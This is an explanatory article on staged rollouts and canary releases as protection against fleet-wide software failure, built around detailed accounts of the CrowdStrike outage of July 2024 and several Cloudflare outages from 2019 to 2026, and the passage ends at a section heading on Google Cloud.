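# Staged rollouts and canary releases as protection against fleet-wide software failure

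## What is a staged rollout, and what is it meant to prevent?

A staged rollout is a way of releasing a software change to a small share of machines first, watching what happens there, and extending the release step by step as long as nothing goes wrong. It is also called a phased rollout, incremental rollout or canary release. It is meant to keep one fault from stopping every machine at once, which can happen wherever many machines run the same software. A spare server protects a company against a broken disk, but it doesn't help if it runs the same faulty program as the server it replaces.

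A fleet is all the machines, installations or running copies that use the same software, whoever owns them. One company may own the whole fleet, as Cloudflare did with the servers it had in more than 180 cities in 2019 to filter and speed up traffic between websites and their visitors. A fleet can also consist of customers' own computers, such as those running the Falcon sensor, a program that the security company CrowdStrike sells and updates. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Australian cybersecurity agency ACSC, applies to both kinds of fleet. It covers laptops and phones as well as cloud services made up of thousands of physical and virtual systems. The running copies of one AI model are also a fleet.

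A company that runs its own servers can undo a release by sending users' requests back to machines with the old version. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that this is harder with software on people's own computers and phones, because the publisher has less control over when each copy is upgraded.

Releases deserve this much care because many failures begin with one. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google deploys changes, reports that new programs and new configurations trigger most of the company's incidents.

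### One release, step by step

Cloudflare's release process in 2019 is a good example. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, by the company's chief technology officer (Graham-Cumming, 2019), describes the steps before any working server received a change. An engineer submitted new code, a build system compiled it, and colleagues reviewed it. Once they approved it, the system built and tested it again. A manager or technical lead then had to approve the release.

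The rollout proper starts at DOG, a data centre like Cloudflare's others except that it carries only employees' traffic. (The name comes from "dogfooding", engineers' term for using one's own product.) According to Graham-Cumming, Cloudflare frequently catches problems there, before any customer has used the code. The next site is PIG, for guinea pig, where the new code handles a small part of non-paying customers' traffic. The code then goes to three sites in different parts of the world, called the Canaries, which serve both paying and non-paying customers, and finally to the whole network. The sequence takes hours or days, depending on the kind of change.

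A staged rollout starts with the people who would lose least from a fault. Each step also exposes the update to a wider variety of conditions, and Graham-Cumming credits the diversity of the network and its customers with making the checks thorough. Variety matters even more when the software runs on customers' own machines. Under the joint guidance, manufacturers should plan for different operating systems, hardware brands, firmware settings and connection speeds.

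Each group in such a sequence is called a ring. At Cloudflare, DOG is the first ring, PIG the second, the three Canaries together the third, and the rest of the world the last. A canary is generally the first small group to get a change, which engineers compare with the rest to find faults. Cloudflare gave the name to its third ring, though DOG and PIG do the same job earlier and on a smaller scale. The word comes from the birds that miners took into coal mines. Canaries are smaller than people and breathe faster, so poisonous gas overcomes them sooner.

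The method depends on comparing the canary with the part of the service without the change, which Google's engineers call the control. In their example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. If it handles only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, instead of 20%. An engineer who looks only at the total may mistake that 1% for ordinary background errors, so the monitoring has to count the canary's errors and the control's separately to reveal the 20% failure rate. The two groups should also run at the same time, because comparing Monday's new version with Sunday's old one mixes the effect of the change with the effect of the weekend.

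A change's bake time is how long it runs in one ring before it may move to the next. Cloudflare gave only the total for the whole sequence, but Amazon has given times for individual stages. AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) announced an account of the company's practice by Clare Liguori, an engineer at its cloud-computing division, and the software vendor Graphite quotes the figures from that account. A typical release waits at least one hour after each "one-box" stage, the smallest step, at least twelve hours after the first group of regions, and at least two to four hours after each later group. Because very little of the code runs during a quiet hour, teams can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function.

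If the canary does worse than the control, the engineers stop the release and roll the machines back to their previous version or setting. The rollback involves one site at Cloudflare's PIG stage but every site in the world after the last ring, and any harm the new version has already done may need a separate repair.

A feature flag turns a piece of installed code on or off for chosen users or regions without a new release, so a company can withdraw one feature and leave the rest of the release in place. AWS recommends the technique for this reason. Suppose a Cloudflare release contains a new way of compressing images. The company could send the code through all four rings with the feature switched off, then switch it on at DOG, at PIG and so on, and switch it off again if pictures came out garbled. According to *Canary Release*, Facebook's first canary was visible only to employees and had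 every flag turned on, so that they would meet the problems in new features early. However, a flag is itself a setting, and flipping it everywhere at once changes the whole fleet. One of Cloudflare's outages in late 2025 involved a control flag of this sort.

In a health-mediated deployment, software checks measurements at each step and automatically continues the rollout, stops it or restores the previous version. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company came to release its programs this way. Each team that owns a service must specify in advance which measurements count as success or failure, how the rollout should proceed and what should happen if it fails. New versions still go to employees first, then to free users and growing shares of the other customers.

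### How it differs from tests, dry runs and A/B tests

Engineers test software before release in an environment they set up for the purpose. According to Google's chapter, this testing cannot find every problem because the test environment never exactly matches the real one and no set of tests covers every situation. Artificial traffic can run through most of the code and still reach few of the states that real users' cookies and stored data produce. Some artificial traffic is also unsafe, since fake orders sent to a live billing system may lead to charges on real credit cards. A staged rollout starts after this testing and involves real users who depend on the software working.

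A dry run also uses real traffic, but the change does not take effect. Cloudflare's web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests to customers' websites, had a "simulate" mode for its rules. A rule in this mode examined each request and recorded what it would have blocked, but did not block anything. Engineers could then see how often the rule would stop legitimate visitors. Google describes a related technique called traffic teeing, in which the new version receives a copy of the traffic but users do not see its responses.

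A dry run of a rule protects requests from the rule's effects, but it does not protect the machine, which still has to spend processor time executing it. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a commentary on Graham-Cumming's account, concludes that simulating something in production is itself a change and carries risk like any other. Cloudflare's worldwide outage of July 2019 began with a rule in simulate mode. A staged rollout limits how many machines a change can reach, whatever the change does to them. An operator who simulated a rule at one site first would have both protections.

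The distinction between a canary and an A/B test is less settled. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something, such as an order form, to two groups of users to learn which works better. Google's engineers call canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", which describes the mechanics accurately, since both methods split a population and compare the groups. *Canary Release* advises keeping them separate because a canary is meant to detect damage within minutes or hours, while an A/B test examines a hypothesis about what users prefer and may need days of data. Running both on the same groups can also spoil the results. The advice seems sound to me for a badly broken release, which nobody should leave running until an experiment reaches statistical significance.

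### The channels through which a fleet changes

Machines change in other ways besides receiving new versions of a program, and an operator may stage one kind of change but send another to every machine at once. Four channels for delivering changes matter most.

Program code is the software itself. Configuration is the set of values that tell the installed software how to behave, such as a time limit or a list of blocked addresses. Detection content is the material a security product uses to recognise attacks, such as descriptions of suspicious behaviour or firewall rules like Cloudflare's. Replicated data are records that a service copies to all its sites so that each can work from its own copy. Examples include the entries that connect a website's name with its address and the regularly updated file that Cloudflare's bot detection reads.

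These channels often run at different speeds. In 2019, Cloudflare's programs took hours or days to get from DOG to the rest of the world, while its configuration went through a system called Quicksilver, which distributed about 350 changes per second. Ninety-nine per cent of those changes reached every machine worldwide within 2.29 seconds. Quicksilver also carried firewall rules, because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. It carried the small programs that customers write to run on Cloudflare's servers too, so code can spread as fast as configuration if someone puts it into the fast channel.

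CrowdStrike made a similar distinction between program updates and configuration data on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how new versions of the sensor program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, the company's frequently updated descriptions of attackers' behaviour, reached the sensors separately and "at operational speed". CrowdStrike classed this content as configuration data and stressed that it was "not code or a kernel driver". The distinction is accurate, but it gave no protection in July 2024, when a faulty content update crashed customers' Windows machines.

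A program's behavior depends on both its code and its inputs, so a wrong input value can stop it just as a coding error can. To address this risk, Cloudflare had by spring 2026 built Snapstone, a tool that packages configuration changes and releases them gradually with monitoring and automatic rollback. Most of the company's internal configuration changes no longer reached the network instantly. A company's claim that it "uses staged rollouts" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which kinds of changes are staged.

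### Defects, triggers and two kinds of fleet-wide failure

A defect is a fault in code, data or model behaviour that makes a failure possible. A trigger is the input, data, date, load or event that makes the defect cause a failure. A defect can exist long before its trigger occurs. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, studied the faults that customers met in a large IBM operating system during the two years after its release, and called software faults "dormant by nature". A fault that first causes a failure in customer use has often been in the code for months or years of development, and it may remain dormant for several more years after release.

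The reported triggers include a heavy workload, a restart after a shutdown, an attempt to recover from another error, and an unusual combination of hardware or software. A few faults seemed to need no special condition. Different classes of trigger also peaked at different times after the release, which makes it harder to choose a bake time.

Suppose a supermarket chain has 4,000 tills that all run the same program. At nine in the morning, head office sends a new price list to every till. One price is missing, the program stops when it reads the empty field, and a minute later no shop can sell anything. This is a push-synchronized failure, which starts across the fleet because one change arrived everywhere at nearly the same moment. If head office had sent the list to ten tills first, only those ten would have stopped. The program may have been unable to handle an empty field for years, but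 the failure is still push-synchronized because the tills failed together when the list reached them all.

Now suppose that in April the chain installs a new version of the till program, shop by shop, over six weeks, and every shop reports normal trading. The new version contains a routine that stops the till if a sale has an earlier time than the previous one. On the last Sunday of October, the clocks go back an hour. In every shop open that night, the tills stop at the first sale after the change. This is a latent-defect failure, in which a shared condition triggers a previously installed defect across the fleet. No release was in progress that night, so there was none to halt.

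The chain had followed the method in April. It started small, widened the release slowly and watched the results for far longer than Cloudflare or Amazon usually would, but no repeated hour occurred during those six weeks. The main question about staged rollouts is therefore which of these two kinds of failure they can catch, and under what conditions.

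## What happened when one update was pushed everywhere at once?

CrowdStrike's content update of July 2024 and Cloudflare's firewall rule of July 2019 both caused simultaneous failures because they were pushed everywhere at once. Both companies had sent the change through a fast channel without stages. The failures are well documented because both companies later published long technical accounts.

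### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the Falcon sensor compares what happens on a computer with descriptions of attackers' behaviour. The sensor's code contains templates, which resemble blank forms with a fixed number of fields. CrowdStrike's engineers fill in the fields with patterns to look for and send the completed forms to customers' machines as Rapid Response Content, packed in "channel files". When something relevant happens on a machine, the code collects one fact for each field and compares these facts with the patterns. A field can also hold a wildcard, which accepts any value.

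Version 7.11 of the sensor became generally available on 28 February 2024. It included a new template for watching named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data and which attackers can abuse. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The mismatch had no effect at first because every piece of content for the template had a wildcard in field 21, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

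The tests missed the mismatch for the same reason. CrowdStrike's engineers had chosen 12 automated test cases for the template and prepared the test content by hand, with a wildcard in field 21 each time. A stress test on 5 March used content designed to match any value. The company's Content Validator, a program that checked new content before release, compared the content with the template's definition, so its check was also based on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The first real content for the template went out on 5 March and three more pieces followed in April, and none caused problems.

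At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more pieces in a new version of Channel File 291. They were meant to detect malicious named pipes that had recently appeared in attacks, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). One had a specific pattern in field 21, so the next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, an error called an out-of-bounds read. A memory printout in the root cause analysis shows 20 valid addresses followed by a 21st entry that does not point to valid memory. The sensor tried to read from that address, and Windows crashed.

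An ordinary application that makes such a mistake usually crashes alone, and the user can restart it. But the part of the sensor that failed runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms the out-of-bounds read from crash reports and explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart like this. Security companies accept the risk because kernel software can observe the whole system, start early and resist attackers who try to disable it.

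According to the root cause analysis, the update's content matched the template's definition, which called for 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. One of the repairs was to make the sensor supply all 21. The company's shorter explanations can give the impression that the update was simply malformed. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, for example, Meyers (2024) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that one configuration "contained an extra input for which there was no defined action".

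CrowdStrike calls the out-of-bounds read "latent". The defect had been on customers' machines since they installed version 7.11, up to twenty weeks before the outage, and the new content triggered it. The machines still failed together because that content reached them in one push.

CrowdStrike did not put the 19 July content through the stages it used for the sensor program. The company says it released the content because the March test had succeeded, it trusted the Content Validator, and the four earlier pieces had performed well. None of that evidence covered a specific pattern in field 21.

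### The damage and the slow recovery

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of the hearing where Meyers testified, includes lawmakers' accounts of grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency-call systems. One lawmaker cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the outage cost $5.4 billion.

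CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty version at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected every machine that connected later. Computers running macOS or Linux were never at risk, since they do not use Channel File 291.

The reversal did not fix the machines that had already crashed. A computer has to be running and connected to download a corrected file, and many of these crashed again each time they started. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart an affected machine so that it might download the corrected file before crashing again. It recommended a network cable because wired machines get online considerably faster than those on Wi-Fi. If restarting failed, somebody had to delete the bad file by hand, and an encrypted disk might require a recovery key first. For a virtual server in the cloud, an administrator could detach its disk, attach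 it to a healthy server, delete the file there and return the disk to the original server.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. The company reported that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its pre-update level on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the outage. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery. However, these percentages cover all Windows sensors, including those that never received the bad file, so they don't measure the proportion of crashed machines that customers had repaired.

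Researchers also measured the effects on American hospitals by scanning their internet-facing systems. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports that 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34.0%, had detectable disruptions immediately after the update. Within six hours, 58.1% of hospital services came back, but 7.8% stayed down for more than 48 hours, even though CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update in little more than an hour. These scans can miss a crashed computer at a nurses' station, so they do not capture all the disruption inside a hospital.

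### The rings that CrowdStrike added

The sixth finding of the root cause analysis is that each new piece of content should go out in a staged rollout. Under the new procedure, content that passes canary testing moves to successively wider rings. Each move starts another period of bake time, in which CrowdStrike monitors the machines for system crashes, sudden increases in false alarms and poor performance, and rolls the content back if it finds them. By 6 August 2024, 18 days after the outage, the company described the new ring process as complete. It had also given customers more control over where and when they receive content.

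CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a new distribution system that moves content through the rings automatically, guided by a few basic measurements of system health that engineers call "golden signals". Content now passes through an early-access phase before general availability. If the company's account is accurate, it went from releasing content without stages to something close to health-mediated deployment within a year.

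The pace of updates limits how long each one can wait. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that the company was still releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day in September 2024, or about one every two hours. If updates take longer than that to pass through all their rollout rings, they overlap, and engineers have to work out which one caused a problem.

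CrowdStrike also repaired the defect and the checks that had missed it. Its build tools now reject a template if its definition and code specify different numbers of fields. New automated tests put a specific pattern in every field instead of wildcards. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mistake in content for this template should no longer cause an out-of-bounds read. The company later added a recovery feature that detects repeated crashes, the problem that had made the reversal so ineffective, and puts the machine into safe mode.

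Staging such updates was not new to the security industry. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell said that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had crashed customers' machines in 2007. By his account, Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally, built a way to automatically restore a computer to a working state, and removed code from the kernel. CrowdStrike made broadly similar changes to its releases and recovery after its own outage 17 years later.

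### Cloudflare, 2 July 2019

Cloudflare's failure came from a rule meant to detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. The rule used a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. Graham-Cumming explains that this expression could make the software evaluating it do an enormous amount of unnecessary work.

The critical part of the expression reduces to `.*.*=.*`. A dot matches any character, and the asterisk after it means "any number of times, including zero". The whole pattern therefore matches any text that contains an equals sign. One `.*` before the equals sign would have been enough, and using two gives the software many ways to divide the same text between them.

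Suppose the text is `x=x`. The software starts by giving the first `.*` as much text as possible. If it then cannot find the equals sign where it needs it, it goes back and tries a different division. This is called backtracking, and it goes as follows:

| Attempt | First `.*` takes | Second `.*` takes | Next character | Is it an equals sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x=x` | nothing | none left | No |
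| 2 | `x=` | `x` | none left | No |
| 3 | `x=` | nothing | `x` | No |
| 4 | `x` | `=x` | none left | No |
| 5 | `x` | `=` | `x` | No |
| 6 | `x` | nothing | `=` | Yes |

On the sixth attempt the equals sign fits, and the last `.*` takes the remaining `x`. Matching these three characters takes 23 steps, counting every small operation. With two x's after the equals sign it takes 33 steps, with three 45, and with twenty 555. These figures fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign. The work grows roughly with the square of the length, so a thousand x's would take about a million steps.

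Text that does not match takes even more steps, because the software has to try every possible division before rejecting it. Twenty x's without an equals sign take 4,067 steps. This matters for a firewall because most requests are harmless and should not match a rule against attacks. A small change to the pattern, such as also requiring a semicolon at the end, can increase the number of steps further. With that change, the software takes 5,353 steps to reject one x followed by an equals sign and twenty more x's.

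In 1968, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a method that avoids backtracking by following all the possible divisions at once. It reads each character a single time, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Cloudflare's firewall used software without that guarantee. The firewall had also had a separate protection against excessive processor use, but an engineer removed it by mistake some weeks earlier, during a rewrite meant to reduce the firewall's processor use.

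Cloudflare's automatic tests did not catch the problem either. They sent the firewall many requests to check that it blocked attacks and let legitimate visitors through, but they did not check for runaway processor use. Timing the tests would not have helped, because the logs show that the new rule did not increase their total running time. The test requests evidently did not trigger the backtracking that real traffic did.

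### From 13:42 to 14:09

The rule passed its tests at 13:37 UTC, and the automatic system began to deploy it worldwide at 13:42. The procedure for firewall rules let engineers send even a minor, non-emergency change like this one to the whole network. Processors that handled web traffic reached nearly 100% use, and visitors to websites that used Cloudflare saw error pages. Traffic on the network soon fell by about 80%.

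Three minutes after the deployment began, an automated test that checks the firewall from outside Cloudflare's network triggered the first alert. Many more followed, for failures in other services and overloaded processors in cities around the world. The engineers at first suspected a new kind of attack. By 14:00 they had identified the firewall as the cause, and at 14:02 somebody proposed a "global terminate", which switches off one component everywhere.

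Cloudflare's staff needed another five minutes to switch the firewall off. They normally logged in to their internal control panel through one of the company's own products, which the outage had also disabled, so they had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. A security feature had also cancelled some employees' credentials because they rarely used the control panel. The ordinary rollback plan was no faster, since it required building the whole firewall twice. A team member switched the firewall off at 14:07, and by 14:09 traffic and processor use were back to expected levels.

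The engineers were more cautious in releasing the repair than the procedure had required them to be with the rule. They moved paying customers' traffic out of one city, then used some of the remaining traffic there to test whether they had found the right cause and whether undoing the change worked. They turned the firewall back on worldwide at 14:52. While it was off, customers lacked its protection, but Cloudflare's other defences kept working.

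Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes of the outage and the slow response, including that a non-emergency rule could reach every machine without a staged rollout. Cloudflare planned to put rules through the same stages as its other software, with an emergency route for active attacks. Its engineers also inspected all 3,868 existing firewall rules for similar patterns, restored the missing protection and began replacing the software that evaluated regular expressions.

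### How fast the changes spread and how soon the harm appeared

The first alert at Cloudflare took three minutes, while Quicksilver normally delivered almost every change within 2.29 seconds. That figure was not measured for this rule, but Graham-Cumming confirms that the rule went worldwide in seconds. An alert after 30 seconds would have shortened the outage, but it would not have spared any part of the network, because the rule would already have reached all of it.

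CrowdStrike's update spread less evenly, because a customer's computer had to be on and connected to receive it. CrowdStrike reversed the update after 78 minutes, at 1:27 a.m. on the US East Coast. Many office computers there were presumably off, so the reversal probably spared a good number of them, but it came far too late for machines that were already online.

Both updates caused harm quickly. Cloudflare's rule caused visible trouble within the three minutes before the first alert. CrowdStrike's sensor failed at the next relevant notification from Windows about named pipes, which Windows uses in normal operation. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* reports from Microsoft's data that crashes of this kind went from none the day before the outage to more than four million on the day. They came from over two million machines,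 and the data covers only customers who share crash reports.

Daily totals cannot show whether a typical machine crashed after ten seconds or ten minutes. Recovery problems are better evidence, because many machines crashed too soon after a restart to download one corrected file.

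## Why do some changes still skip the staged path?

Companies that release programs in stages still send other changes everywhere at once, partly because they regard settings as data rather than software. Customers also expect settings to apply within seconds, and security teams want to respond to an attack before it spreads. Companies also have to build stages for each new kind of change. All of these reasons applied to Cloudflare. After its July 2019 outage, the company promised to stage its firewall rules, but in November 2025 a file for another product went to the whole network at once and stopped most of its traffic.

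### Why companies keep a fast channel

In its posts on the repairs after the November outage, Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges that it had staged its program releases but not its configuration changes. This difference presumably lasted so long because a new configuration value looks like a much smaller change than a new program.

Customers' own settings travelled through the same fast channel, Quicksilver, and Graham-Cumming wrote in 2019 that customers had "come to love" its speed. A customer's mistake usually harms only that customer's websites, but Cloudflare's staff could send changes just as fast, and their mistakes could affect every customer's websites.

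Security is a stronger reason to skip the staged path. Researchers often publish a working demonstration of a new attack so that people can test their defences, but attackers can use it too. In May 2019 Cloudflare quickly deployed a rule against a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, and saw a large increase in attempted attacks shortly after the flaw became public. Its firewall team handled 476 change requests in 60 days that year, or about one every three hours.

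The danger of an attack justifies a fast route for the SharePoint rule, but not for the routine improvement that caused the July outage. Cloudflare built the fast route for emergencies and then used it for everything. By December 2025, the company had concluded that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

Cloudflare's teams could already stage their configuration changes before 2026, but doing so took each team considerable effort, and many changes were released without staging. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) had already described a system in which engineers wrote configuration as source code, colleagues reviewed it, and automatic canary tests tried it on a limited number of live servers first.

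### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management service estimates whether a request to a website comes from a person or an automated program. A machine-learning model scores each request, and customers can block requests with bad scores. The model reads a file that lists the roughly 60 traits, or features, it considers in each request. According to Cloudflare (2025), a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and the company sent each new version to its entire network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

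A system that generates a new file every five minutes produces 288 files a day. No engineer could review them all, and a rollout lasting hours would never finish, because a newer file would replace each one first.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions in the database, which spreads its data over many machines. Users normally query combined tables in a section called `default`, which draw on underlying tables in a section called `r0`. Before the change, a user who asked for a list of columns saw only those in `default`. The engineers wanted each query to run under the account of the user who started it, so that one user's bad query could not affect others. As part of this work, they made the tables in `r0` visible too.

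The query that built the feature file selected all the columns of a table by name, without specifying the section. It now also returned the columns from `r0`, which filled the file with duplicates.

On each server, the software that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the new file contained more. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled, from 60 to over 200.) The software detected the excess and produced an error, but the surrounding code used `unwrap`, a command in the Rust programming language that stops the program if an operation has failed. The program that handled web traffic therefore failed, and visitors saw error pages. The failure was push-synchronized because the defect was already on the servers, but the file that triggered it reached them all together.

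Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the traffic-handling program at the time, and both versions read the bad file. The new version failed as described. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked many real people.

The first serious failures began at 11:20 according to the post's text, but at 11:28 according to its timeline. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. The engineers first investigated a storage service that was responding badly. They also suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to fail at the same time. A workaround reduced the harm at 13:05. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had an older, working file in place worldwide. The last services recovered at 17:06.

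So the main disruption lasted about three hours, and everything was back to normal after nearly six. Cloudflare's later repair plan gives about two hours and ten minutes, which does not fit the timeline. The company called the outage its worst since 2019.

### How a gradual change fed a file that went everywhere

Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions change to one part of the database at a time. The query for the feature file produced a bad file if it ran on a part with the change, and a good one otherwise. Either file then went to the whole network, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, depending on the latest file. This pattern is unusual for an internal error, and it strengthened the engineers' suspicion of an attack. Once every part of the database had the new permissions, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

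Suppose a tenth of the database machines had the change, and each query ran on a machine chosen at random. In an ordinary staged rollout, a fault on a tenth of the machines would harm about a tenth of the users. In this case, each file would have a 10% chance of being bad, and a bad file would harm everyone until the next good one arrived. With twelve files an hour, the chance of at least one bad file in an hour would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The average harm is the same in both cases, but here everyone who uses the database's output would have complete failures part of the time.

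Comparing a canary with a control would not have helped much either. The updated database machines answered queries correctly, so comparing them with the others would have revealed little wrong. The errors appeared on the web servers, which all received the same file, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

Cloudflare would have had to stage the file itself. If a new file had gone to a few servers first, those running the new version of the program would have failed when they read it, and the rest of the network could have kept the previous file.

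Cloudflare's 2019 promise covered only firewall rules, so it did not apply to the feature file, which belonged to a different product. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first outage, another instantly deployed configuration change caused a second one.

### Code Orange and Snapstone

On 19 December, Cloudflare announced "Code Orange: Fail Small", a repair programme that took priority over all other engineering work. The company had declared a Code Orange only once before. The programme covered rollouts, how services behave when something fails, and how staff get access to their tools in an emergency.

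Cloudflare planned to extend its health-mediated releases from programs to the configuration of all production systems by the end of March 2026. It announced on 1 May that the work was complete.

Snapstone, the tool that stages configuration changes, removes much of the effort that had deterred teams. A team defines a unit, such as a data file like the one in November or a single control flag, and Snapstone stages it wherever Cloudflare uses it. Cloudflare expects that if the November change were repeated, the system would detect the failure before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because the bad file caused errors as soon as a server loaded it, but Cloudflare does not give a bake time for a file that changes every five minutes.

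Frequent releases can still be staged, at least when they are a few hours apart. Cloudflare has split the system that runs its customers' programs into separate services for different groups of customers, and a change goes first to the service for non-paying customers. In one week in spring 2026, the company started more than 50 deployments of this system, about seven a day. Each moved through the network in waves, often overlapping with earlier and later releases.

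In December, Cloudflare planned to introduce controlled deployment for any configuration change, but in May it claimed this only "in most cases", and not for the settings that customers change themselves. Snapstone also depends on people to recognise what needs staging. Engineers can add a dangerous kind of change to the tool when a risk review or an incident reveals it. In November, the danger came from a connection between database permissions and bot detection that nobody had noticed.

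### The outage of 20 February 2026

Code Orange itself led to an outage two months after it began. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it will accept traffic for those addresses. If Cloudflare withdraws an announcement, traffic can no longer reach the customer's service. Staff had removed addresses by hand when customers asked, according to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026). Code Orange aimed to replace risky manual steps like this one, so engineers wrote a task that would regularly look up the addresses awaiting deletion and delete them.

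The task sent the address system a request with the label `pending_delete` but no value for it. The server treated the label as missing and returned every block of addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare. The task then started deleting those blocks, along with the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products.

It ran from 17:56 UTC until an engineer stopped it at 18:46, and in those 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. At that pace it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. Many customers could restore their own addresses through Cloudflare's control panel, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings on Cloudflare's servers, and the last of these came back at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as six hours and seven minutes, but the time from 17:56 to 23:03 is five hours and seven minutes.

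Cloudflare's tests had missed the fault. Its engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what would happen if the task changed customers' data on its own. The artificial data in the test environment was also inadequate.

Three-quarters of the blocks stayed in place because the task worked through its list gradually and an engineer found it and shut it down before it finished. The task was slow, like a staged rollout, but it did not pause to check whether the first deletions had caused harm, and each deletion took effect across the network immediately. Cloudflare was already building staged checks for changes to the address system, but they were not ready.

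Installing the new program on a few machines first would have given little protection, because a single running copy could delete addresses from the central database that the whole network used. The same was true of the feature file in November, because one query could supply every server. In both cases, the staged rollout had to happen between the database's output and the servers. Cloudflare now plans to do this for addresses by taking snapshots of the data and releasing each one gradually, so that it can stop a bad snapshot early and quickly return to the previous one.

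### What governments and Microsoft ask for

In *Safe Software Deployment*, CISA, FBI and ACSC advise manufacturers to put all code and configuration changes through defined phases. Under that advice, CrowdStrike's detection content and Cloudflare's feature file would not be exempt on the grounds that they are only data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) presented the guidance as a response to problems like the CrowdStrike outage, and CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google contributed to it.

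The guidance is voluntary, however, and sets no minimum canary size or bake time. It advises manufacturers to consider how fast urgent security fixes should go out compared with routine content, but lets them decide. The Australian agency's notice about the guidance still lists 25 October 2024 as its last update.

Microsoft has more leverage, because security companies need its cooperation to work closely with Windows. Four months after the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft (2024) announced that members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for makers of security software, would have to release all updates to their security products gradually, in rings, and monitor the effects. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) lists this as a requirement of version 3.0 of the programme, and quotes a CrowdStrike executive, Alex Ionescu, who says that his company has met all the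 new standards.

A company that does not comply can lose its membership. David Weston, the Microsoft executive responsible for operating system security, says in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices* that vendors who cannot meet the requirements cannot be partners. Losing membership matters commercially because, for example, Microsoft requires it of any company whose antivirus software uses an early-launch driver, which starts before most other drivers so that it can check them for malicious code.

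Weston considers staged deployment the most important of the new measures, even though Microsoft is also helping security companies move their software out of the Windows kernel. A program outside the kernel can still make a computer unusable, for instance if a faulty antivirus signature makes it delete a system file. With rings, he argues, a bad update harms only a small share of computers, whatever the fault is. This holds as long as the fault becomes apparent while the update is still in an early ring.

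When Weston gave the interview in mid-2025, dozens of companies had met the requirements and others were still changing their code or product designs. Microsoft lists deployment rings among its measures for making Windows more reliable. Splashtop (2026), which makes remote-support software, mentioned its safe deployment practices when it announced that it had joined the programme.

People outside the programme can't easily judge how strict the requirement is. Microsoft's public list of membership conditions, which may be older than version 3.0, does not mention rings. It requires members to meet "all program requirements" and sign a non-disclosure agreement. A customer who wants to know how many rings a product's updates pass through, or how long they stay in each, has to ask the vendor.

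These rules also leave much of the problem to companies' own judgement. Microsoft's conditions apply to security products on Windows computers, not to the servers of a company like Cloudflare. The governments' guidance does cover cloud services, but Cloudflare decided to stage its configuration changes more than a year after the guidance became available, following two outages in three weeks.

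## What happens when the defect is already installed everywhere?

Every ring of a staged rollout can stay healthy while the software carries a latent defect, which causes a failure later when a shared condition triggers it. The trigger was replicated data at Google in 2025, a rare but valid customer setting at Fastly in 2021, a change in an outside service for Firefox in 2022, and heavy load at Microsoft in 2026. A date can also be the trigger, as with the supermarket tills, and so can a counter reaching its maximum value.

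### Replicated data: Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

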